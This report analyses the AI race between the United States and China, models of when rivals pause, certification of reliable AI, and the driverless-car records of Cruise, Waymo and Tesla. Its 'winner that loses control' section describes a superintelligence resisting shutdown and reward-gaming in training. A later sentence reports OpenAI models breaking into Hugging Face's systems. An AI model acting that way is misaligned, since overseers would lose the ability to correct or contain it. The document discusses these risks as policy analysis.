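Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in self-improving AI would be decisive. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that gets through. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. There is no direct evidence for either view.

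A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before that happens, so a lead in AI is most likely to provoke an attack when the other side believes it will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would start a nuclear war over what looks like harmless research, and think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. If one country could see its rival's AI improving explosively, it might attack while it still could.

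### Theft and copying

A follower may not have to repeat the leader's research. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that o1 helped OpenAI's competitors just by showing that the approach worked. They also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had trained models on answers from Anthropic's models, which they collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in more than 16 million exchanges.

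Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. AI research spreads more easily, through papers, products and staff who change jobs. However, anyone who steals a model still needs the chips to run it.

Theft also becomes less useful as progress accelerates. Suppose the follower in the doubling example steals the leader's latest model every month and takes a month to get it running. It is now one month behind instead of six. But in month 29 alone, the leader becomes almost nine times as capable.

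Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious threat. He wrote in 2024 that China could steal an American model, use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and win by being less careful. He concludes that American developers need far better security. That is a reason to secure the laboratories before speeding up, because faster research at insecure American laboratories also helps China.

### A winner that loses control

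All of this assumes that the winner controls its AI, and Rendall and colleagues explain why it might not. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, but a system can learn to earn the reward in ways they didn't intend, or behave differently once training is over. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it couldn't achieve those goals once it was off. If it succeeded, the country that built it would have gained nothing by winning the race.

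Suppose, using invented numbers, that hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70% but lowers its chance of controlling the result from 90% to 60%. Its chance of winning a prize it can use falls from 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If its rival hurries too, the danger that someone loses control rises further.

Loss of control becomes a more serious problem as the expected prize grows. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why the United States would still control an AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer mattered. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and loss of control are highest in that same case. A winner might still keep control, because a powerful system won't necessarily disobey.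 But developers would have to learn how to ensure that it obeys, and a race gives them less time to do so.

Aschenbrenner uses this to argue for getting further ahead, because a country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to make its AI safe, which it couldn't do with a two-month lead. This is reasonable, and it agrees with the Armstrong model, in which only a long lead allows the leader to be careful. But it works only if the leader is willing to use up its lead, and a six-month delay would use up all of a six-month lead.

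Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accepting American safety rules or losing a war. The plan also depends on an American government that cares about those rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

### When the country behind takes a gamble

A lead might not make the race safer even if the leader is careful, because the laggard also chooses when to deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states competing over a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each decides whether to deploy it early or wait, and both learn to use it more safely over time.

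In an invented example, winning is worth 0 to each state and a disaster −100. Losing is worth −80 because the states are bitter enemies. If the laggard waits, it has a 20% chance of winning safely and an 80% chance of losing, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × (−80) = −64. If it deploys now, it has a 45% chance of winning, a 25% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −25 − 24 = −49. It therefore deploys now because the expected payoff is higher, despite the risk of disaster.

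| Laggard's situation | Expected result of waiting | Expected result of deploying early |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter enemies | −64 | −49 |
| Moderate rivals (losing is worth −30) | −24 | −34 |
| Bitter enemies, but early deployment wins only 10% of the time | −64 | −77 |
| Bitter enemies, but the laggard has caught up and has a 50% chance if it waits | −40 | −49 |

Only the laggard in the first row gambles. This matches Stafford and colleagues' finding that a laggard is dangerous when it is bitterly opposed to the leader and close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls because it no longer needs to hurry. In the Armstrong model, however, narrowing the gap never reduces the danger.

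The belief that a lead will be decisive makes this worse because it makes losing seem closer to a disaster, even if the two countries have no other quarrel.

Making the technology safer can also backfire. Suppose researchers cut the chance of disaster from early deployment from 25% to 10%, and the chance of simply losing rises to 45%. For the moderate rival, early deployment is now worth −23.5, slightly better than waiting. It therefore deploys, and the risk it creates rises from zero to 10%. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. The bitter enemy was going to deploy anyway, so the same improvement cuts the risk it creates from 25% to 10%. Risk compensation is a reason to make large safety improvements rather than none.

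### When both countries would rather stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would stop developing superintelligence. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are also at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

In their model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, so $W=1$ means that the winner takes all. Losing control harms both states by $C$. Unlike in the Armstrong model, losing control can be much worse than losing the race.

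Let $L$ be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With the settings in the paper's main example, a state whose rival pauses does better by pausing too when

$$C\ge 5.18\,WL-1.$$

If the rival races, pausing is better only when

$$C\ge 19.7\,WL-1.$$

The second threshold is higher because pausing alone reduces a state's chance of winning, from 50% to 18% in a level race. The formulas produce four possible outcomes, and the table gives the values of $C$ that lead to each when the winner takes all.

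| Outcome | What the states do | Level race | Leader has an 88% chance if both do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. In a level race, they would both pause if they trusted each other. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in this kind of "trust dilemma". But if one country has a clear lead, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. As in Stafford's model, the leader's caution doesn't guarantee safety.

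A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If $W$ falls from 1 to 0.7 in a level race, states begin to consider a joint pause when $C$ is 0.8 instead of 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does when $C$ is 5.9 instead of 8.9. In a compatible result for AGI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that rivals no longer deploy early at an expected loss if the winner shares enough of the prize. An American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with China could therefore make both countries safer, if China believed it.

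Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more willing to pause when the outcome is less certain. In their equations, somebody always builds superintelligence and the uncertainty is about who wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. The model also assumes that each state chooses once and that both fear a loss of control equally. It ends the race with the first superintelligence, but a loser that kept building could still cause a catastrophe.

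Governments' actions depend on how large they believe $C$ to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, an international summit and the creation of government safety institutes. The evidence since then is mixed. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office. But in November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Four days later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails.

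### Is the race with China real, and must America win it?

American leaders of both parties treat the AI race as a fact. Arbel and Tokson quote the White House's 2025 plan for AI, which compares the AI race to the space race, and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere". Vice President JD Vance feared that an American pause could leave the country enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

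There is good evidence that China is competing. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI. jacquesthibs reports that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Aschenbrenner says China built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, which would help it run enormous data centres.

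It is less clear that China's government is racing towards superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues see no public sign of it. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The US government's policy is also inconsistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. But a secret Chinese programme would leave few public signs, and China could change course quickly.

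Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition between the countries has no finish line. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but military technology keeps developing and spreading. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or forcing it to submit. Politicians who say America must win should therefore explain which of these they mean. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but that the government should weigh its benefits against the risks, as it does for medicines and cars.

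Their argument is stronger for ordinary AI, where copying is quick and a lead brings a temporary gain, than for self-improving AI. They write that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, which they doubt will happen because returns usually diminish and electricity and hardware are limited. The doubling example shows that even exponential growth isn't enough, so a decisive lead would require more than they suppose. But if progress did accelerate, a rival that entered the cycle six months later could fall much further behind before catching up, whereas they expect it to catch up at once. They also accept that superintelligence might bring enormous strategic advantages, and they oppose racing for it mainly because nobody yet knows how to control it.

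Fear of a Chinese victory is a better reason to keep up with China than to try to win. If neither country has a decisive lead, neither can dominate the other. The United States could help maintain that balance by protecting its models from theft, keeping its nuclear deterrent secure and negotiating a pace of development that both sides can verify. Keeping up would still require speed if China raced and progress accelerated sharply, because even a short delay might then be dangerous. But if the United States tried to get far enough ahead to dominate China, China would have the same reason to hurry.

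## What certified reliability is worth in high-stakes sectors

A hospital choosing software can usually wait for a safer system, though a government that fears defeat may feel that it can't. When an error could kill a patient or ruin a client, buyers want proof that a product works, so the largest prize in such a market may go to the first product they can trust rather than the first one on sale. That would give developers who want the prize a selfish reason to be careful.

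Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system saves a hospital $10 on each scan it reads, while each error costs the hospital $50,000. The first system on the market makes one error in 1,000 scans. Its errors cost an average of $50 a scan, so the hospital would lose $40 a scan even if the system were free. Another system arrives a year later and makes one error in 100,000 scans. Its errors cost an average of 50 cents a scan, so the hospital would pay up to $9.50 a scan for it, and this second system takes the whole market.

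The argument from reliability works only where errors are expensive. An advertising agency might save the same $10 on each draft, but an error costs it only $5 to fix. The early system's errors cost the agency an average of half a cent a draft, so it has almost nothing to gain by waiting.

### Bengio's bet for Europe

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, applied this argument to Europe in the Financial Times on April 21, 2026. *Europe's AI endgame? Bet on reliability* argues that Europe is unlikely to beat the United States and China by building the biggest models and should instead lead in AI that people can check and trust. According to a summary by AI Directory, Bengio thinks many companies have hit an "adoption wall" because AI can be confidently wrong, which is a serious problem in healthcare, finance, energy and aerospace.

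Bengio wants a European research institution for reliable and secure AI, with public funding of hundreds of millions of euros a year. His reason, quoted in HuffPost's *Yoshua Bengio, Premio Turing, sobre el retraso europeo en IA*, is that market pressure steers safety research towards quick fixes and away from the basic work that formal guarantees of reliability would require.

If reliability were the biggest prize, companies ought to be paying for the basic work themselves, but the prize has not been enough to change what they fund. They may expect the work to take too long, or expect competitors to copy the results.

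Bengio's evidence for the wall is that 88% of firms use AI in at least one part of their business, but only 1% of leaders consider their AI strategies mature. Verma (2026), in *Smart Enough to Fail. Stupid Enough to Do It Again*, notes that the figures come from two McKinsey surveys of different groups. The survey behind the 88% does support the general point, since only a third of its companies were scaling up their use of AI, but it doesn't show that unreliable models are holding companies back. Verma blames a shortage of people who know how to fit new technology into a factory or a hospital.

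Both writers have a stake in their own diagnoses. Verma acknowledges running a company that sells this kind of help. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build trustworthy AI. In September 2026, Canada and Germany awarded the nonprofit CAN$300 million, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We're losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*.

Nguyen makes a similar case for the United States in *Assuring Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen expects the market to split. Independently tested systems would sell at higher prices to hospitals, banks and government, and untested ones would serve everyone else. Chinese systems would struggle in the higher-priced market, because a European procurement officer can't justify a purchase with a certificate from Beijing.

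Nguyen's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread quickly in January 2026, and within days researchers found serious security holes and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry. Many businesses then banned it. This supports the idea of a ceiling on untested products, but OpenClaw had already spread among users who didn't ask for proof. Nguyen gives no prices or sales figures to show how much more buyers pay for tested AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a Deloitte finding that organisations which see AI's results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt it. That difference is modest, and it may arise because organisations that already like AI judge its results more kindly.

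### Why buyers need a certificate

Certification is a finding by an independent or official body that a product meets a stated standard of safety or reliability. Buyers need it because they often can't judge quality for themselves. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't do this in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

Suppose half of all suppliers sell a reliable AI system that is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to provide. The other half sell an unreliable one that is worth $20 and costs $10. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $60. The reliable suppliers would lose $10 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only unreliable systems remain and will then pay at most $20. If a certificate costs $15 per sale and only reliable systems can get one, a reliable supplier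 can charge up to $100 and make up to $15 per sale.

A good reputation can do some of the same work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that customers have to pay a supplier extra to keep it honest. A supplier that secretly switches to the unreliable system saves $60 a sale until its customers find out, and then loses their business. It stays honest only if the business is worth more than the saving. If $m$ is its profit on each honest sale, $S$ is the saving and $r$ is the interest rate over the time customers take to find out, the condition is

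$$m\ge r\times S.$$

At 10% a year, a supplier whose customers find out after one year needs a profit of at least $6 a sale. If customers take five years to find out, $r$ rises to 61% and the supplier needs about $37. So reputation works poorly where failures are rare and slow to appear, as they are with many of the worst dangers. It also works poorly on a company that expects the race to end soon, because the company cares little about the profits it would lose later. Belief in a winner-takes-all prize therefore weakens an ordinary reason to be careful.

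Customers may also punish a careful company for another company's failure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* notes that the construction of nuclear power stations stagnated for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Careful operators suffered along with careless ones. If one AI disaster would hurt every developer in the same way, each of them gains less from its own good record. A certificate helps because an examiner checks each product separately before the customer buys it.

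### How much proof a low failure rate needs

Reliability is hardest to achieve in long tasks. If an AI agent needs 50 steps to finish a job and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly with probability

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61.$$

To complete a 50-step task 99% of the time, an AI agent could fail at only about one step in 5,000, assuming that errors are independent and that one uncaught error spoils the task. An agent that makes errors at 1% of steps but catches and corrects nine out of ten of them would succeed about 95% of the time.

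The developer also has to demonstrate the failure rate. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5%:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 10,000 trials a day |
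|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |

A single failure during testing raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If a doctor spent ten minutes checking each result, even three million trials would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

Suppose the better of the two scan readers actually makes just one error in 100,000 scans but has passed only 3,000 tests. Its developer has then shown only that the error rate is below one in 1,000, so a cautious hospital will treat it like its worse rival. The hospital is buying evidence of reliability along with the scan reader, so a developer that skipped the tests has a less valuable product.

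The trials must also resemble real use. Nguyen describes a diagnostic system that performs well on thousands of cases and then fails badly on the first case unlike any in its training. More tests on familiar cases wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Mathematical proof would avoid the counting, which is why Bengio wants research on formal guarantees. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme that seeks such guarantees for AI. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains that frontier AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected. The agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools. It also thought a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

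### When customers find out

The race game of Han and colleagues, in which players choose Safe or Unsafe in each round, can show how much customers' distrust would change a developer's behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the public may find out about an Unsafe move. If it does, nobody buys that player's product in that round, and a Safe rival gets all the sales.

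Let $q$ be the chance that an Unsafe player is found out. In the paper's main settings, sales are worth 4 a round, safety costs 1, and Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, which wins them a larger share of the sales. Leaving aside the final prize and the risk of a disaster, a player can expect the following income per round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4*q* |
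| Play Unsafe | 2.4 × (1 − *q*) | 2 × (1 − *q*<sup>2</sup>) |

If unsafe players are never found out, Unsafe earns more than Safe against either kind of rival. Safe earns more once $q$, the chance that an unsafe player is found out, exceeds 58% against a Safe rival or 43% against an Unsafe one. The threshold is lower against an Unsafe rival because the safe player picks up the customers that rival loses.

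The final prize can outweigh all this if it is close. In a race of 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, an Unsafe player that beats a Safe one earns 150 a round from the prize and at most 2.4 from sales. Being found out every time would cost it less than 2% of its income. Customers can therefore discipline a developer that depends on sales, but not one that expects to win a much larger prize soon.

### No profit before approval

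Customers' distrust would matter more if it put the prize at risk. Vaccine makers come close to facing this risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) notes that a vaccine maker can't collect its prize until it has shown the authorities that the vaccine is safe and that it followed the procedures. The winner of an AI race can usually release its product without doing so. The paper describes this difference but doesn't model it, though a rough model is easy to work out.

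In a short race against a careful rival, for example, being careful might be worth 1 and being careless 3 if nothing goes wrong. If a regulator approves careless work only with probability $a$, and a rejected product earns nothing, the careless developer's expected payoff is $3a$. Being careful is then the better choice whenever $a$ is below one third, even if carelessness never causes an accident. In the original game, by contrast, careful play would spread only once the risk of a setback reached 78%.

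An approval rule of this kind would make safe development viable under competition, as Fernández Domingos and Han recommend after their experiment. It would also produce knowledge. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. Drug companies do the research because they can't sell without it, and the institute thinks AI companies lack a comparable motive.

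A voluntary certificate could have some of the same effect. Han and Lenaerts's team modelled a similar scheme, in which players may pledge to be safe and face a penalty if they break the pledge. Those who refuse to pledge face no penalty, but players willing to pledge play unsafely when racing against them. The scheme reduces unsafe play across much of the range of risks where everyone would gain from safety, and it doesn't curb risk-taking where players would gain from that instead. But when punishment harms the punisher as much as the cheat, some players pledge and then play unsafely. A certificate from a weak auditor would presumably attract the same kind of player.

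### What exactly would an examiner certify?

An examiner can certify an AI that reads scans because it has one task, but a general-purpose model has no fixed specification, since people can ask it for almost anything. Verma goes further in objecting to Bengio, arguing that reliability is a property of the deployment, not of the AI. An engineer approving a system for a production line needs to know how it performs there, with those materials and under those regulations, which no proof about the model alone can establish.

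A partial answer is to certify a particular version of a model for a particular use, but the reward may then go to a company other than the frontier developer. If a medical software firm builds a product on the developer's model, runs the trials and gets the certificate, the firm earns much of the extra price, while the developer sells the firm the same model it sells everyone else. Specialised AI would be easier to certify, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* observes that general-purpose models are making more and more of it obsolete.

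Models also change faster than anyone can audit them. A test that takes 300 days is out of date before it ends if the developer replaces its model every few months. Verma expects each new generation to break the methods that verified the last one. Customers can keep using an old, certified version, but they miss later improvements, including security fixes. Nguyen responds to worries about cost by arguing that developers pay for compliance once or periodically, while distrust keeps growing. That is less reassuring if developers must pay again for every new model.

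### The uses that need no certificate

Much of the demand for AI comes from programming, marketing and everyday chat, where customers rarely ask for a certificate. Suppose a developer could earn $40 billion a year from these uses and $4 billion from certified ones. Holding back its model for six months of tests would cost it $20 billion in ordinary sales, as much as it would earn from five years of certified sales. It would do better to release the model to ordinary customers immediately and to hospitals after testing. The certified market would then reward careful testing without slowing the race.

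Nguyen hopes that buyers will enlarge the market for certified AI. Large companies could write safety requirements into their contracts, and insurers, which already price the risk of cyberattacks, could charge less for tested AI. These steps would make certificates worth more, but only if there are enough good examiners. Nguyen warns that most of the money for independent testing now comes from a small group of philanthropists and from the laboratories being tested, and proposes that Congress spend $50 million to $100 million a year on evaluation for defence, health and critical services.

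Certification is also a race, because hospitals that have trained their staff on one approved system may not want to switch, and the first company certified can influence the standard that later ones have to meet. Nguyen makes the same argument about countries, predicting that purchases in the next three years will create dependencies lasting a generation. This prediction closely resembles the claims about AI itself that have encouraged haste.

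Still, certification is a better goal to race toward. A developer that rushes through its tests may fail them, so if the examiner is competent, the quickest way to win is to build a system that works. The danger is that developers will seek out the most lenient examiner instead.

### The certificates that exist now

The best-known AI certificate concerns companies rather than products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An outside auditor certifies organisations that follow it. Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. The certificate doesn't establish how often Anthropic's models make mistakes, so a hospital can't use it to work out the cost of errors.

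The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, each for a stated purpose. Most makers had to show only that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which can take far less evidence than a new drug needs. The agency partly addresses the problem of constant change by letting manufacturers describe in advance the updates they plan and the tests they will run on them. They can then make those updates without applying again.

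The European Union's AI Act provides for a CE mark on AI for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The same label already appears on toys and electrical goods. For most of these high-risk uses, the supplier carries out the assessment itself, so customers can hold the supplier responsible but have no independent finding that the system is reliable.

None of these certifies that a frontier model is safe. METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish what they find, but they have no agreed standard for passing or failing a model. The Times of Israel reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began work on a standards body in September 2026.

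### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed making such tests compulsory. Anthropic had previously asked governments mainly for transparency, because it wasn't clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and used the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as his model.

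Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or reverse a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. The examiners could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

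This would add an outside examination of the frontier model itself and the power to keep it off the market, both of which current certificates lack. For these four dangers, it would turn the AI race into something like the vaccine version of the game. But it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to trust a scan reader. The four tests don't measure how accurately a model reads scans, so a model that misread one in ten could pass them all. Aircraft certification covers both everyday reliability and catastrophic risk, because an ordinary failure in an aircraft can be catastrophic.

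The proposal also has a gap where the race is most dangerous. It lets the government block deployment, but a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were not working for customers either, so certifying finished products would have come too late. Amodei's November proposals would narrow this gap because they also cover training and internal use.

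By November, Bengio had also moved beyond the case he made in April. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wanted companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI. A premium for trustworthy products can influence a company that needs customers' trust, but one that expects self-improving AI to give it a decisive lead may not think it will need customers for much longer.

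## How speed and caution have fared in cars, aircraft and medicine

Carmakers, aircraft makers and medical companies expect to need their customers for decades, and many also need a regulator's permission to operate. If reliability is worth more than speed anywhere, it should be in these industries. The closest comparison is between two driverless taxi companies that ran the same kind of service on the same San Francisco streets in 2023.

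### Cruise's expansion and closure

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. Cruise began carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging them in June 2022. Parker, Guerrero and Melendez (2025) report in *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* that Cruise then launched in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and set a target of ten cities by the end of 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted $1 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. GM lost about $2 billion on Cruise in 2022.

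On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The other driver started the accident, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) identifies several failures in Cruise's design. The car had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. After running her over, it misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could look at the scene.

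The next day, Cruise briefed its regulators without mentioning the dragging. Its staff relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part. In a report that Cruise (2024) released, the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the federal road-safety regulator a false record to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

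The $500,000 fine was trivial beside the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). California did Cruise far more harm by suspending its permit on October 24, 2023. Cruise then grounded its whole American fleet, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only reason.

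Nobody has shown that Cruise's hurry caused the crash. Understanding AI thought that pressure to meet the growth targets may have contributed to the company's mistakes. It is easier to show that Cruise was expanding on thin evidence. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. By the benchmark that Waymo uses for San Francisco, human drivers have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, or about two in five million. A driver no safer than that would still have a chance of

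$$e^{-0.39\times 5}\approx 14\%$$

of getting through five million miles without one. Even a spotless record would therefore have been weak evidence that Cruise's cars were safer than people.

### Waymo's slower growth

Waymo, the company whose files Levandowski took, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS is a research institute funded by American insurers.

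By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over the same distance, while its own cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. Its cars had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 or so it calculates for human drivers.

These are the company's own figures, but the IIHS independently reached a similar result, finding 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, lists some limits of that comparison. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so an alert driver would be harder to beat. Half of Waymo's crashes also happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

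Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison. Americans suffer roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, a rate that would mean three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault.

Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. The company began freeway service in 2025 and paused it in May 2026 because cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, after Waymo had made corrections, three of its taxis entered another construction closure and a fourth tried to pass police cars that were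 holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The federal regulator was also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an earlier software fix.

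So a company with an excellent average record can still release a feature too early and fail to repair it at the first attempt. But Waymo suffered much less for its mistake than Cruise did. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, and the DMV banned the cars only from the roads where they had failed. Waymo kept its ordinary city service and the income from it.

Waymo opened to the public first and Cruise was trying to catch up, so the contrast between them doesn't show that coming second is an advantage. Waymo also had a richer parent, Google's owner Alphabet, which could fund it through years of losses. That money and, as in the Armstrong model, its long lead may partly explain Waymo's caution.

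### Tesla sold first

Tesla is the best argument for haste. In 2015, it gave customers Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. A year later, it began selling a package called Full Self-Driving, although no Tesla could drive itself. Customers paid in advance for a capability the company promised to deliver through software updates.

The United States doesn't require carmakers to get approval before they sell driver assistance, and Tesla told its customers to supervise the car at all times. When the robotaxi company Cruise was collapsing, Fortune (2023) called Tesla's approach shrewd because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had avoided the risks of running cars without drivers. Telling customers to supervise the car also let Tesla blame the driver when something went wrong.

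Supervision is a weak safeguard, however. The IIHS notes that watching an automated system is monotonous, people's attention fades, and many drivers trust such systems too much. In 2024, after reviewing hundreds of Autopilot crashes, the federal regulator identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company partly responsible for a 2019 death and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict.

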